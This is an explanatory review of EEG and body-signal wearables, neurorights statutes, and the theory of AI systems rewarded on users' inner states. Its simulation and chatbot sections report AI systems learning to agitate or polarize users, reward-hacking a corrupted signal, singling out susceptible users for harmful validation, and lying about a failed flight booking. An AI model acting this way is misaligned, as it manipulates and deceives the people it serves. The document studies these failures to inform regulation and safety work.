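# AI systems that optimize on brain and body signals, and the law of neurorights

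## What the signals are and what it means to optimize on them

Some consumer devices measure activity in a person's brain or body and use the measurements to choose what that person hears or sees. Earbuds, headbands, watches, headsets and laptops with cameras can all do this. The measurements matter because software can use them to infer a person's inner state (mood, arousal, attention, trust, preference or belief), as distinct from behavior. Lawmakers in several countries have started to respond, partly through neurorights, which are proposed or enacted rights against unauthorized reading or altering of the brain and mind.

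In February 2026 NextSense launched Smartbuds, earbuds with six sensors for electroencephalography (EEG), which records the brain's electrical activity through the skin (SoundGuys, *NextSense Smartbuds bring EEG brain sensors to wireless earbuds*, 2026). When the sensors detect deep sleep, the earbuds play a soft burst of pink noise, which sounds similar to steady rain. The noise is meant to strengthen slow waves, the large synchronized pulses of deep sleep (Shure, *What is slow wave boost?*, on the company's help pages). The earbuds also count these waves (Shure, *How Smartbuds improve your sleep*), so they measure the same quantity they try to raise.

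*Closed-Loop Acoustic Stimulation of Slow Oscillations Using a Wireless EEG Headband* (Jongejan, van der Heijden and Talamini, 2026) describes a laboratory system that used forehead electrodes and a pair of bedside speakers. The headband sampled the brain signal 256 times a second. Software fitted a sine wave to the latest 1.6 seconds of signal, looking for a rhythm of roughly one cycle per second. If the curve fitted well enough, the software extended it to forecast the signal. If the forecast put the chosen point of the wave 24 to 34 milliseconds ahead, the speakers played a pulse of pink noise a tenth of a second long. The software then fitted the next stretch of signal, which the sound might already have changed. Engineers call this a closed loop because the system measures a person, acts on the person, measures again and adjusts.

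The loop worked as its designers intended, within limits. Sixteen of 26 healthy young volunteers gave usable data; poor headband signal alone ruled out five. Comparing half-minute blocks with the sound on and off, the team found about 22% more power at slow-wave frequencies in the headband recording and about 24% more on laboratory equipment, counting only the frequencies where the difference was significant. The study covered a single night, the experimenters switched the stimulation on and paused it by hand, and Talamini is an inventor of the patented method. The pulses also landed slightly closer together around their target when the sound was on. Jongejan and colleagues suggest a "snowball effect", in which stimulation makes the waves more prominent and so easier to hit next time. That would mean the device was changing the signal that controlled it, but the laboratory equipment did not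 confirm the difference in timing.

### What the sensors pick up

EEG electrodes touch the scalp, the forehead or the skin of the ear. Analysts usually sort the recording by frequency. In *Where can I experiment more with Smartbuds?*, Shure lists the common associations: delta activity with deep sleep, alpha with relaxed wakefulness, and beta with alertness and mental effort. Shure also warns users that interpretations of brain state are approximate.

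Electromyography (EMG) records the electrical activity that motor nerves trigger in muscles, and a wristband can do it. Meta's wristband detects the intent to move before any visible movement, according to *All the World's Neural Data, No Common Rule* (2026), an advisory from the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine.

A watch measures heart rate with a photoplethysmograph (PPG), which shines light into the skin and measures how much returns. That amount varies with the volume of blood in the tissue. *Stress Detection Using Wearable Physiological and Sociometric Sensors* (2026) pairs PPG with skin conductance, a measure of perspiration, using electrodes on the fingers. Some wearables, such as the one in *An Energy Efficient Wearable for Monitoring Elderly People Health* (2026), have both sensors in one case.

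Gaze, voice and face can be recorded with only cameras and microphones. *egoEMOTION* (2025) had volunteers wear glasses that filmed each eye 90 times a second and a chest belt that monitored the heart, while a webcam filmed the face. *Beyond neural data* (Pintarelli and Oxley, 2025), a statement for the World Economic Forum's council on neurotechnology, says that gaze can reveal attention and mental load, and that heart-rate variability (the unevenness of the gaps between beats) can indicate stress. Unlike the other signals, voice and face can be recorded without the person wearing anything. *Techno-emotional projection in human–GenAI relationships* describes companies letting AI applications take in voice patterns, facial expressions and breathing rate to personalize what they offer.

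The sensors discussed here measure voltage, light and sound. States such as stress and interest are inferred from those measurements, with accuracy that varies considerably by signal and state. The term "body signal" covers measurements such as heart rate, skin conductance, voice, gaze and facial movement when someone uses them to infer an inner state. "Neural data" means information produced by measuring nervous-system activity, though this definition raises problems.

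### Two legal lines that cut across the sensors

The central nervous system is the brain and spinal cord. The peripheral nervous system is the network of nerves connecting them to the rest of the body. It carries commands out and sensations back, and part of it controls involuntary functions such as heart rate and digestion. Several American statutes use this division to define what they cover. Connecticut's covers only measurements of central nervous system activity, while California's and Colorado's cover both systems (Victory, 2025, *The “Neural Data” Goldilocks Problem*). An EEG earbud therefore produces neural data under all three states' laws, but an EMG wristband probably does not under Connecticut's.

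Peripheral nerves help set heart rate, but the law firm Arnold & Porter (2025) treats it as data from the circulatory system. On that reading, it falls outside California's definition of neural data, which excludes anything inferred from "nonneural information". State laws generally target direct measurement and don't cover inferences from downstream signs such as a pulse or a facial expression, according to Risk Management Magazine's *State of Mind* (2026).

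Lawmakers had a reason to limit which signals the statutes cover. Victory points out that typing on a keyboard also involves signals from brain to nerve to hand, and that a law treating all typing as sensitive neural data would be unworkable. But brain and muscle signals are harder to separate than the statutes assume. *Earable Platform with Integrated Simultaneous EEG Sensing and Auditory Stimulation* (Lee, Uppal and colleagues, 2026) describes an in-ear device that was built to record brain rhythms but also detected eye blinks and jaw clenches. Because one electrode recorded brain and muscle together, an engineer would have to separate the two signals before a lawyer could apply a rule that covers only central nervous system activity.

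The word "biometric" causes a more basic confusion, because in most laws it means a body measurement that can identify a person, such as a fingerprint. *Beyond neural data* (Magee, Ienca and Farahany, 2024) notes that California's consumer privacy act protects biometric data that can establish identity, and that the Illinois biometric statute lists retina and iris scans, fingerprints, voiceprints, and scans of hand or face geometry. A voice recording can supply a voiceprint, which shows who is speaking, but its pitch and pace may also show that the speaker is anxious. A rule about identification deals with the voiceprint, which a company doesn't need if the customer has already logged in. The paper proposes a wider category, "cognitive biometrics", for any neural or biosensor data that someone could process to infer a mental state.

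### Sensing, inferring, adapting, optimizing

A device can stop at any of several stages, and much of the debate about regulation is confused because people use one word for all of them.

Sensing means recording a signal. Inferring turns the recording into a statement about the person, called *inferred data*. *Synheart Emotion* (2025) describes a typical process for a smartwatch. The watch samples blood volume 64 times a second. Software filters out noise, finds the peaks, measures the gaps between beats and summarizes them in a few statistics. A classifier then outputs one of three labels, Baseline, Stress or Amusement, with a confidence score. It outputs one of these labels even if the wearer is grieving or bored. *Defining neurodata and neurotechnology*, from the ICO, Britain's data-protection regulator, makes a similar point about brain sensors, whose output is often binary and far from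 mind reading.

People disagree about where sensing ends and inference begins. The British regulator counts an alertness reading from a headband as "first order data" and reserves "inferences" for predictions based on it. LaCasse reports in *New OECD report examines neural data governance issues* that the 16 neurotechnology firms in an October 2026 OECD study separate physiological data from inferred data, which can include conclusions about a person's emotions. A statute that protects "the data" could therefore cover the alertness score under the regulator's definition but miss it under the firms' definition.

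Some devices only infer the wearer's state. *Brain-sensing headphones know when your focus starts to drift* (White, 2026) describes headphones that use 12 EEG sensors to give the wearer readings of focus and fatigue, and the wearer decides whether to take a break. A device adapts when it changes its own behavior in response to what it infers. *Noise-blocking earbuds adapt to your body's rhythm for restful slumber* (White, 2026) describes sleep earbuds that alter their masking noise according to the wearer's heart rhythm.

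An earbud that adapts to its wearer can follow a fixed rule, such as turning up the sound of rain when the wearer's pulse rises above 70. An optimizing device changes its rule to raise or lower some number. An optimizing earbud would try rain, surf and a low hum on different nights, record the wearer's pulse, and shift toward whichever sound lowered it most. An engineer can list in advance everything a fixed-rule device will do, but for an optimizing device the engineer specifies the number to raise or lower, and the device's behavior depends on the results of its trials.

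People can also do the optimizing, so the distinction between optimizing and following a fixed rule is not sharp. The Amsterdam headband followed one fixed rule all night. But if a manufacturer compared thousands of nights and shipped whichever volume and timing produced the most slow waves, the product would be optimizing on a brain signal, with a software update as part of the loop.

*Closed-loop cognitive state control* (Mourad, 2026) contrasts neurofeedback, in which a person watches a reading of their own brain activity and learns to regulate it, with a proposed system that forecasts a lapse in the user's performance and chooses the intervention itself. Mourad acknowledges that the proposed system has not been built or tested, but the same contrast applies to products.

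### Context, reward and target

A recommender is software that picks items for a person from a large collection. It predicts a score for each item, such as the chance that the person will play a song to the end, and shows the items with the highest scores. An affective-signal recommender also uses signals of the person's emotion or arousal to pick items.

Many such systems learn by trial and error, a method called reinforcement learning. After each choice the system receives a number, the reward, and training adjusts the way it chooses so that rewards add up to as much as possible. With r₁, r₂, r₃ for the rewards after successive choices, the usual objective is the expected value of

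r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …

where γ is a number between 0 and 1 that sets how much later rewards count. At γ = 0 only the next reward matters. With γ near 1, a choice that earns little now can still pay off if it leaves the person in a condition that earns more later. The objective, in general, is whatever quantity training or tuning pushes a system to maximize, and the formula has no place in it for what the designers hoped that quantity would stand for.

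A brain or body signal can enter this machinery as context, as reward or as a target.

A system can use a signal as context for a choice that it scores on something else. For example, a running app reads the runner's pulse and picks songs to match the pace, but its reward depends on whether the runner skips the song. A higher or lower pulse doesn't directly change the reward.

When the signal is used as the reward, the system learns to maximize it. For example, a video app on a headset could estimate arousal from the viewer's eyes after every clip and learn to show the clips that raise it most. If s is the arousal estimate, the reward is r = s, so a higher estimate always means a higher reward.

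When the signal is a target, the user chooses its set point. On a gym treadmill with a heart-rate mode, for example, the runner enters 130 beats a minute, and the machine changes the slope to hold the pulse there. Athletech News reports that NextSense is developing "relax" and "focus" modes that would adjust audio in real time toward a state the user picks. Hearing Review describes a European project on earbuds whose audio engine adapts sound to influence brain states.

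A target is one kind of reward. If s is the runner's pulse and s* is the set point, the treadmill maximizes r = −(s − s*)², which is largest when the pulse is exactly 130. The treadmill differs from the video app because the runner chose s* and the machine gains no reward by pushing past it. Both safeguards can weaken. Nobody can enter "focus" as a number, so a company has to decide which brain pattern counts as focus, and the user's only choice is whether to press a button with that label.

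A signal can also cause harm when the system uses it only as context. A shopping app that is rewarded for purchases and takes a fatigue estimate as context can learn that tired people buy more and time its offers for when a person is tired, even if it was never rewarded for making anyone tired.

Even a target that the user freely chose is usually a proxy, a measurable stand-in for what the person cares about. People want deep sleep partly because it supports memory. *Closed-Loop Acoustic Stimulation Enhances Sleep Oscillations But Not Memory Performance* tested timed pink noise, much as the Amsterdam team did. The noise strengthened the sleep rhythm, which a device tuned on slow waves would have registered as a success, but memory did not improve.

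### Data, inference, use or objective

Lawmakers could intervene at several points in a system like the headset that learns to raise arousal. A rule on data would require the viewer's consent before the headset records their eyes. A rule on inference would restrict computing an arousal score, whether from eye recordings or any other data. A rule on use might allow the score for adjusting screen comfort but forbid it for choosing advertisements. A rule on the objective would forbid training the app to raise arousal, whatever data it used.

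It is not settled which point regulation should target. Stanford Law School's *What Are Neural Data?* (2024) finds it unclear whether regulation should aim at neural data, the technology, its users, its developers or the harms. Pintarelli and Oxley want rules on harmful inferences, regardless of their source. In September 2026 the European Union's advisory group on ethics in science called for a systemic approach that moves the focus away from individual devices and the privacy of neural data, according to ERA Portal Austria's *Experts call for a new approach to Neuro-AI governance* (2026).

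The choice matters because a company can comply with a strict rule of one kind and still do what a rule of another kind would have prevented. *Synheart Emotion* does all its computing on the wearer's device and sends nothing to the cloud. This helps protect mental privacy, meaning control over who may learn about one's inner states. But the video app could also keep every arousal score on the headset and still learn, evening after evening, how to agitate the wearer. That harm is closer to a violation of cognitive liberty, the claimed right to self-determination over one's own brain and mental experience.

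The question for each law is therefore whether it constrains the data, the inference, the use or the objective. Most importantly, does it limit what a system may do to a person's inner state once the company lawfully holds the recording?

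## Theory and simulation: what a system learns when the reward is a person's inner state

A headset app that learns to raise a viewer's arousal can increase its reward in two ways. It can find clips that excite the viewer as they are now, or it can put the viewer in a state where almost any clip excites them. Computer scientists have studied the second possibility mostly with news feeds and chatbots in mind, but the same mathematics applies when the reward comes from brain or body signals.

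### A feed with two kinds of item

Let s be a person's inner state and y a noisy signal of s. The system takes an action a, such as playing a clip. The person's next state depends on the current state and the action, and is s′ with probability P(s′ | s, a). The system computes a reward from y and learns to maximize the discounted sum of rewards, where γ again sets how much later rewards count. Each action therefore affects both the next reward and the person's state going into every later clip.

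Suppose a feed offers calming items and agitating items, and its user is either calm or agitated. These are the average rewards:

| Item | Who sees it | Reward | State afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Calming | Calm or agitated user | 0.5 | Calm |
| Agitating | Calm user | 0.4 | Agitated |
| Agitating | Agitated user | 0.9 | Agitated |

For a calm user, the calming item gives the higher immediate reward. Over ten items, though, a feed that always calms gets a total reward of 10 × 0.5 = 5.0, while a feed that always agitates gets 0.4 + 9 × 0.9 = 8.5, because the first item changes the user's state and raises the reward for each later one. The agitating feed is ahead after two items.

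Agitating a calm user lowers the reward by 0.1 at the first step and raises it by 0.4 at every later step. With a discount factor of γ, the later gains add up to 0.4γ/(1 − γ), which is larger than 0.1 whenever γ is above 0.2. Engineers commonly set γ above 0.9. When γ is below 0.2, the system leaves calm users alone, but it keeps already agitated users agitated even when γ = 0, because a reward of 0.9 is larger than 0.5.

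The feed in this example learned to agitate users without anyone intending it and without any sensor error. The system doesn't need to identify the user's current state, because the rule "always agitate" is the same in every state. It could learn the same rule from clicks if agitated people click more, so a law that covered only brain and body signals would miss a feed trained on clicks.

### When the sensor is wrong

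Wearables misread people often, and it is tempting to count that as protection. Random error gives very little.

If the reward is a yes-or-no reading, a reward of 0.4 means a 40% chance of "yes". If the sensor flips 30% of its readings at random, a true chance p becomes 0.7p + 0.3(1 − p), or 0.3 + 0.4p. The rewards of 0.4, 0.5 and 0.9 then become 0.46, 0.50 and 0.66. The immediate loss from agitating a calm user falls from 0.1 to 0.04, and the later gain falls from 0.4 to 0.16. Both shrink by the same factor, so the threshold stays at γ = 0.2 and the best policy doesn't change. But learning is slower, because the system now needs about six times as many trials to tell a calming item from an agitating one for a calm user.

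*Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of 58 studies of faulty rewards in language-model training, gives a general formula for how a checker's errors affect the reward. If the correct answer is "yes" with probability p, and the checker gives false positives at rate ρ⁺ and false negatives at rate ρ⁻, the expected reading is ρ⁺ + (1 − ρ⁺ − ρ⁻)p. When 1 − ρ⁺ − ρ⁻ is positive, better policies still score higher on average. When it is zero, the system can't learn from the reward, and when it is negative, the system learns the reverse of what its designers intended.

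Experiments on language models mostly show that training tolerates errors in the reward. In one experiment from Gupta and Joshi's survey, a model's score on a mathematics test rose from 4.82% to 72.02% even though the experimenters had flipped the rewards on 40% of the questions. With clean rewards it reached 75.85%. *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough* (2026) reports that peak scores on programming tests fell from 0.892 to 0.869 when both error rates rose from 5% to 30%, though with a single random seed. However, another model in the survey collapsed when 30% of the rewards were flipped, and random error can lower the final score when the training budget is fixed.

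*Reinforcement Learning with Perturbed Rewards* (2018) shows that, for yes-or-no rewards, an engineer who knows the error rates can also correct for them. In the feed example, (0.66 − 0.3)/0.4 recovers the original 0.9. This correction would be bad for the user, because a less noisy reward leads the system to the agitating policy sooner.

Systematic error is different because it depends on the situation, so the system can steer toward situations where the error raises the measured reward. Suppose instead that the true chance of enjoying an agitating item is 0.4 for calm and agitated users alike. Always showing calming items is then best for the user at any γ. Suppose also that the sensor registers a racing pulse as enjoyment, and so records half of the true "no" responses as "yes" when an agitated user watches an agitating item. The measured reward there is 0.4 + 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.7. The sensor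 is wrong 30% of the time in that situation and never elsewhere, yet always showing agitating items now scores higher whenever γ is above one third. Over ten items, the agitating feed records a total of 6.7 and the calming feed 5.0, but the user's real total is 4.0 with the agitating feed and 5.0 with the calming one.

The size of this effect varies because a model may not find the policy that earns the most reward during training. In one experiment in the survey, a model's true score fell from 85.6% to 0.6% when it was trained with a checker that wrongly approved any answer containing the word "python". When a flaw worked only half the time, the model did not exploit it.

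Even a more capable learner couldn't tell from the sensor alone that the sensor is biased. In *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel*, Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues (2017) proved that if any pattern of error is possible, every policy has a worst-case loss at least half as large as the worst policy's. The proof pairs each world with a mirror image in which the good states are bad and the errors are reversed, so that both worlds produce identical readings. They give the example of a house robot that gets maximum reward in the shower because water has short-circuited its reward sensor. Without outside information, the robot can't tell whether the shower reward or the reward for baking cakes is corrupt. A wearable that infers excitement from a pulse has the same problem, so its maker would need another source of information, such as the wearer's own reports.

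### Whether a short horizon prevents it

The threshold in the feed example suggests that setting γ to zero would be an easy remedy, because the system would then have no reason to invest in the user's future state. Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020) tested whether this works in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-Induced Distributional Shift*, a study of what happens when an algorithm's choices change the people or data it encounters next. They call an incentive hidden when a learner behaves as if the incentive were absent, and they asked what might reveal it.

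One of their tests is a game in which a program plays against its own previous move. Defecting always earns half a point more now, while cooperating adds a full point to the next round. A program that counts only the current reward (γ = 0) should always defect, and ordinary learners did. The researchers then added an outer loop called population-based training, which runs many learners side by side and periodically replaces the weakest fifth with copies of the strongest. With large populations, the programs often cooperated. Each learner still counted only its current reward, but the outer loop favored those whose earlier cooperation had raised their later rewards. A simpler learner with no outer loop also failed the test in three of five runs.

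In a toy news recommender, the same outer loop produced accurate predictions sooner and shifted users' interests faster and further. Krueger and colleagues had built the shift in interests into the simulation, so the result shows only that a change of training method can amplify it. They tried rotating learners among separate copies of the environment so that no learner would benefit from its own earlier influence. This worked in the small tests but failed in the recommender.

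Companies also have outer loops. A firm that tests two versions of an app and keeps the one that retains more users after a month is selecting for effects over a month, whatever discount factor γ its engineers set. Some firms now reward long-term effects directly. *Long-term User Engagement Optimization through Model-agnostic Downstream Rewards Learning* (2026) describes rewards for deeper sessions and retention that Pinterest tested on live users and then deployed across several parts of its service. This deployment shows that long horizons are in commercial use. The paper reports better engagement and retention, but these results are not evidence that anyone's preferences shifted.

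No single setting of γ guards against the harms of both short and long horizons. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) gives clickbait as an example of short-horizon harm. Clickbait brings immediate reward but erodes the user's trust, and only a system that looks further ahead will account for that loss. The paper also proves that, when an irreversible change in a person is possible, a long enough horizon makes the change optimal if the long-run average reward after it exceeds the best available without it. The feed example nearly meets these conditions, with an average reward of 0.9 after the change against 0.5 without it, except that a calming item can undo the agitation.

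*User Tampering in Reinforcement Learning Recommender Systems* (Kasirzadeh and Evans, 2021) trained a recommender that did look ahead. It offered five simulated users, ranging from strong left to strong right, 30 political articles in a row, choosing a left-wing, centrist or right-wing source for each article. Its only inputs were which articles it had shown and which ones the user had clicked. The researchers programmed partisan users to become more likely to click their own side's articles after seeing the other side's, a simplified version of a finding about social media.

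The resulting policy had three stages. For a left-wing user, the recommender spent roughly the first quarter of the session testing which articles the user clicked. In the second quarter, it showed mostly right-wing articles, which the user rarely clicked. For the rest of the session, it showed left-wing articles and got clicks from a user who had become more partisan. For right-wing users, it showed mostly left-wing articles in the second stage and right-wing articles in the third. The centrist user, whom the researchers had not made polarizable, got centrist articles. The same stages appeared with partisan users the recommender had not encountered before.

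A crude alternative policy, which recommended at random for the first third and then stuck with whichever source had done best, earned similar rewards. The manipulative recommender would therefore have lost little reward by giving up manipulation, but the small gain was enough that training repeatedly produced it.

### Measuring and penalizing an induced preference shift

An induced preference shift occurs when a system's choices change what a user wants. These shifts are hard to measure because people's preferences also change for other reasons. To isolate the system's effect, a company would have to know what the user would have come to want without it.

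*Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems* (Carroll, Dragan and colleagues, 2022) proposes a way to estimate how a recommender will shift users' preferences before it goes live. The method first trains a model on old logs of what users saw and chose, so that the model learns how their preferences change. It then runs the new recommender on users simulated by that model. It judges each item they choose by their current preferences and by two baselines: the preferences they started with, and those they would have developed with a recommender that picks at random. The second baseline stands in for natural change. Something is wrong if a recommender looks good only by the preferences it has itself produced.

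The two extra scores can also go into the training reward, where they act as a penalty. In a simulation with ten-step histories, the totals came out as follows:

| System | By current preferences | By starting preferences | By natural preferences | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short-sighted, no penalty | 5.71 | 1.99 | 2.01 | 9.69 |
| Long-horizon, no penalty | 7.49 | −0.08 | −1.09 | 6.33 |
| Long-horizon, with penalty | 5.28 | 6.21 | 4.57 | 16.05 |

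The long-horizon system without a penalty got the most engagement and changed its users' preferences the most. Judged by their original preferences, its recommendations ended up with almost no value. The penalty prevented this. However, the sum in the last column is what the penalized system was trained to maximize, so its rise shows only that the training worked. Whether the users were better off depends on whether the baselines are the right ones. The penalty also reduced engagement by about 30%, which Carroll and colleagues call slight, though a company might disagree.

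The method relies on the learned model of users, which overestimated the worst system's score. An unpenalized recommender trained on simulated users had an estimated score of 7.17 but a true score of 3.36. The model still ranked the systems correctly. A wearable may allow a better baseline than a random feed, because the maker can switch the adaptation off for some users or on some nights, much as the Amsterdam headband study alternated half-minutes with and without sound.

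The choice of baseline is partly a moral question. A 2024 paper by Carroll and colleagues illustrates the difficulty with a model in which a person's reward function can change. Bob dislikes conspiracy videos and would rate the first one at −100. Watching it turns him into a conspiracy theorist who rates each later one at +100. A system that maximizes the sum of Bob's ratings, each counted as he gives it, will convert him whenever it has three or more steps, and he will approve once converted.

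Scoring everything by Bob's first preferences avoids this, but it would lock in the wishes of a man who started as a conspiracy theorist and later had doubts. Scoring by his final preferences is worse still, since the system can then shape the preferences it is scored by. The paper compares eight such objectives, and each either rewards undesirable influence or is too cautious to be of much use. The most cautious one allows a policy only if every possible version of the person prefers it to the system doing nothing, which in Bob's case rules out everything except doing nothing.

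Later work has broadened the problem. *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* (2026) extends this model to cover changes in a society's values as well as a user's. It cites Kanwal and Tran (2026), who would redefine alignment as "regulating how AI systems influence the evolution of human preferences". *Balancing Benefits and Risks* (2025) simulates a social media user who acts partly from habit and partly from planning. The aftereffects of the user's long sessions feed back into what the recommender learns. *Causally-Informed Reinforcement Learning for Adaptive Emotion-Aware Social Media Recommendation* (2025) is closer to a recommender that uses emotional signals. It criticizes rewards based on clicks and viewing time for neglecting emotional stability, and warns of feedback loops in which provocative content becomes dominant.

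### Chatbots that train on approval and on feelings

A language model has many more ways to influence a person than a recommender does, because it writes its own items, while a recommender can only choose among existing ones.

In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small chatbot model, on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from users simulated by other language models. Each round of training pushed the chatbot toward replies that got a thumbs up. It started out well behaved, but within a few rounds it was encouraging users who wanted to hear that drug use or violence was fine. It also learned to report success when a flight booking failed and the user could not see the failure.

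In the more striking experiment, the researchers made only 2% of the simulated users in therapy-style chats susceptible, meaning that they would reward harmful validation. The chatbot learned to recognize these users from background text about their character and gave harmful advice only to them. Standard tests for flattery and toxicity showed no difference between it and the original model. A body signal that reveals loneliness or fatigue might also let a chatbot identify susceptible users, though nobody tested that.

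Two safeguards did poorly. Mixing in safety training, even when it made up three quarters of the data, barely reduced the harm in the therapy chats, though it did improve the test scores. Having a second model screen out bad conversations helped in some settings, but in the booking task the chatbot stopped lying and learned to talk users out of the trip instead. All these results came from horizons of one or two steps. Longer horizons, up to ten steps, added little, which Williams and colleagues attribute to unstable training.

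*RLVER* (Wang, Ma and colleagues, 2025) trains a chatbot on a simulated user's feelings rather than on a rating. The simulated user, also a language model, keeps an emotion score from 0 to 100 and updates it after every reply. The reward is the final score divided by 100, which is about as direct a case of reward equalling inner state (r = s) as the literature offers. With this training, the small model Qwen2.5-7B rose from 13.3 to 79.2 on a benchmark of emotional support, and the share of conversations that ended with the simulated user in a very bad mood fell from 76% to 9%.

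Wang and colleagues present this as a way to build more empathetic chatbots, and the replies may well be kinder. But by default the same model played the user in both training and the benchmark, so part of the gain could come from learning to raise that particular model's mood score. Their setup also resembles the therapy chats in which the other team found harm. A mood score can rise whether the chatbot helped the person or just told them what they wanted to hear.

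Evidence from a commercial system is more mixed. *Who's in Charge?* (2026) examined a preference model, the component that scores replies when a company trains an assistant. The researchers drew several replies from Claude Sonnet 4.5 for each prompt and kept the one with the highest score, to see what stronger optimization would favor. The preference model did not strongly favor replies that take over a user's own judgment, although raw user feedback would suggest otherwise. So a company that trains on its own preference model may avoid some of the problems that Williams and colleagues found with direct ratings. The paper adds that such models may capture momentary satisfaction and miss longer-term effects.

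### What counts as manipulation

Several of these papers describe their systems as manipulating people. At least four definitions of manipulation are in use, and whether the word fits these systems depends on which one is applied. Lawmakers who want to prohibit manipulation also have to choose among them.

The first requires that the manipulator intend to move someone by illegitimate means, a condition that is hard to apply to software. The chatbot in the therapy study wrote out its reasoning before it replied, and it nearly always justified harmful advice by appealing to the user's well-being. Williams and colleagues doubt that such text reliably reflects how the model reached its answer. Kasirzadeh and Evans propose a test that doesn't require knowing the system's intent. It compares the policy the system learned with the one it would have learned if its actions had no effect on the user's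 preferences. If the two differ anywhere, the system is exploiting its influence. The agitating feed fails this test because it would have learned to show calming items to calm users if its items couldn't change anyone's state.

On a second view, manipulation is hidden influence. The failed flight booking qualifies, since the user could not see the error. It is less clear whether the feed does, because a company could print "this feed will agitate you" across the top of the screen without changing how the feed works or what it learns.

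A third definition depends on whether the influence bypasses the person's reason. *Moral Change or Noise?* (2025) makes a related distinction between legitimate changes of preference, which an AI system should follow, and illegitimate ones, which it might ignore. Careful deliberation counts toward legitimacy. But lulling someone with pink noise bypasses reason entirely, and a person who bought the earbuds for that purpose has no complaint. An agitating item might be accurate news about a danger, which gives the reader a reason to be agitated.

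The fourth approach is based on harm. Researchers can measure some harms, but somebody has to decide whose standard applies, as with Bob. The feed example as it stands contains only rewards and no harm, and a fan of horror films might be delighted with it. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (2026) combines approaches in experiments with people in the United States, Britain and India. It measures how often a model uses manipulative techniques and, separately, how much people's beliefs and behavior change. A model can score high on one measure and low on the other. In the first study in *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* (2025), coders sorted chatbots' replies to a goodbye by technique, such as appealing to fear of missing out or ignoring the user's wish to leave.

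One objection to treating an induced preference shift as manipulation is that a good argument would count as manipulation too. Teachers, novelists, friends and advertisers all change people's inner states on purpose, and few people propose to ban them.

Krueger and colleagues want to remove a system's incentive to change people's preferences without forbidding the change itself, and they don't want to prevent changes that come from good arguments or evidence. A program that teaches music could still change what a student likes, as long as its training doesn't reward that change. This approach works for music lessons but not for therapy apps, because their purpose is to change an inner state. Carroll and colleagues name therapy chatbots and educational assistants as systems whose main value may lie in their influence.

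Another reply is that personalized systems are more precise. *Large Language Models Should Learn Personalized Rather Than Aggregated Human Preferences* (2026) argues that advertising and propaganda must appeal broadly, whereas a personalized system can fit its message to one person's biases and emotional weak points. This seems right, but the difference is one of degree, since a good salesperson also reads faces and tailors the pitch. The salesperson can do this with only one customer at a time, though, and the customer can read the salesperson's face in return.

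The objection does show that no formula over states and rewards can separate manipulation from help. As the 2024 paper points out, one can retell Bob's story so that the influence looks desirable without changing any number in the model. The distinction depends on what the person asked for or would accept. A runner who sets a treadmill to hold a heart rate of 130 beats a minute seems unmanipulated, even though the machine is acting on the runner's heart, because the runner asked for it. A rule about objectives would therefore have to say who may choose the target.

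### What simulated users cannot show

In each recommender simulation, the researchers wrote the rule for how users change. In one, interest in a topic always rises after exposure, and in another, partisans' views harden after contact with the other side. Carroll and colleagues acknowledge that they chose a setting in which a long-horizon system would act on its incentive to shift preferences, and that not all real settings will be like that. These studies are good evidence that an optimizer will find a way to change users if one exists, but they can't establish that real people change in these ways, or by how much.

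Language models make simulated users more lifelike, but the users' weaknesses and defenses still come from a prompt. *EIBench* (2026), which tests chatbots on tasks such as calming angry customers, uses a simulated user with running scores for anger and trust. Its prompt includes instructions not to accept apologies too quickly and caps the usual change per reply at eight points. A chatbot that does well on the benchmark has learned to satisfy a simulated user that follows those instructions.

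Real people might be harder to manipulate than simulated users. *Moloch's Bargain* (2025), which trained language models to win over simulated audiences, notes that actual users can draw on outside knowledge and punish fabrication. But real people might also be easier to manipulate, since a simulated session lasts one to thirty steps and a person may wear a device every night for years. The simulated users in the recommender and chatbot studies also have no bodies, so their signals don't lag, drift or fade with repetition as a pulse or an EEG trace can.

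Williams and colleagues did not use real participants because of the cost and ethical problems of repeatedly deploying a harmful chatbot. They point to a separate study, with lower stakes, in which people who rated a model's answers were misled in similar ways. For brain and body signals, the missing quantity is the reward from an agitated person, which the feed example sets at 0.9. If it were 0.45, the calming feed would win at every value of γ. Only measurements on people can settle which number is closer.

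## Measurement studies: how much brain and body signals reveal

A system learns more slowly when its sensors have random error, but it can't train on an inner state that they don't reveal at all. Published decoding accuracies range from chance to above 97%, and much of that spread comes from how researchers set up their tests.

### What an accuracy figure means

A decoder is a program that learns from labeled recordings to assign a state, such as "calm" or "sad", to a new recording. Its accuracy means little without the chance level, the score expected from guessing. How to interpret the accuracy also depends on what the test and training recordings had in common.

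In *Beware of Overestimated Decoding Performance Arising from Temporal Autocorrelations in Electroencephalogram Signals*, Xu, Wang and colleagues (2024) put 64-electrode caps on ten watermelons and recorded each one for more than an hour. They cut the recordings into short samples and gave each sample one of four emotion labels, following the schedule of a well-known experiment on people. Chance accuracy was therefore 25%. A simple neural network labeled 89% of samples correctly when the training and test data included samples from the same continuous stretch of recording. When the researchers put each stretch entirely in either the training or the test data, accuracy fell to 25%.

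Electrical noise drifts slowly, so samples taken seconds apart resemble each other. The network had learned to recognize which stretch of the recording a sample came from, and that determined the label. The same thing happened when the team gave equally meaningless emotion labels to recordings of ten people listening to speech (74% and 25%). Xu and colleagues add that many decoding studies avoid this mistake.

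*Best Practices in EEG Analysis* (2026) recommends splitting the data into training and test sets by session, block or person. Testing on people who weren't in the training data is like giving a headset to a new customer, while testing on new recordings from people who were is like using a headset that has had weeks to adapt to its owner. *The role of data partitioning on the performance of EEG-based deep learning* (2025), which compared more than 100,000 trained models, recommends splitting by person unless a within-person analysis is acceptable.

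### Attention and emotion from EEG

Beiramvand, Koivula and Lipping (2026), in *Practical flow state detection*, tested two consumer headsets, the Muse-S on 29 people and the Emotiv Insight on 16. Participants played Tetris at the speed they found most absorbing and rested for a minute between rounds. The decoder classified each minute as play, labeled "flow", or rest, so guessing would be right about 50% of the time. With randomly split data, its accuracy was about 93% on the Muse and 97% on the Emotiv. On people left out of its training data, accuracy was 78–83% on the Muse and 72–76% on the Emotiv. Accuracy for individual Emotiv wearers ranged from 56% to 97%.

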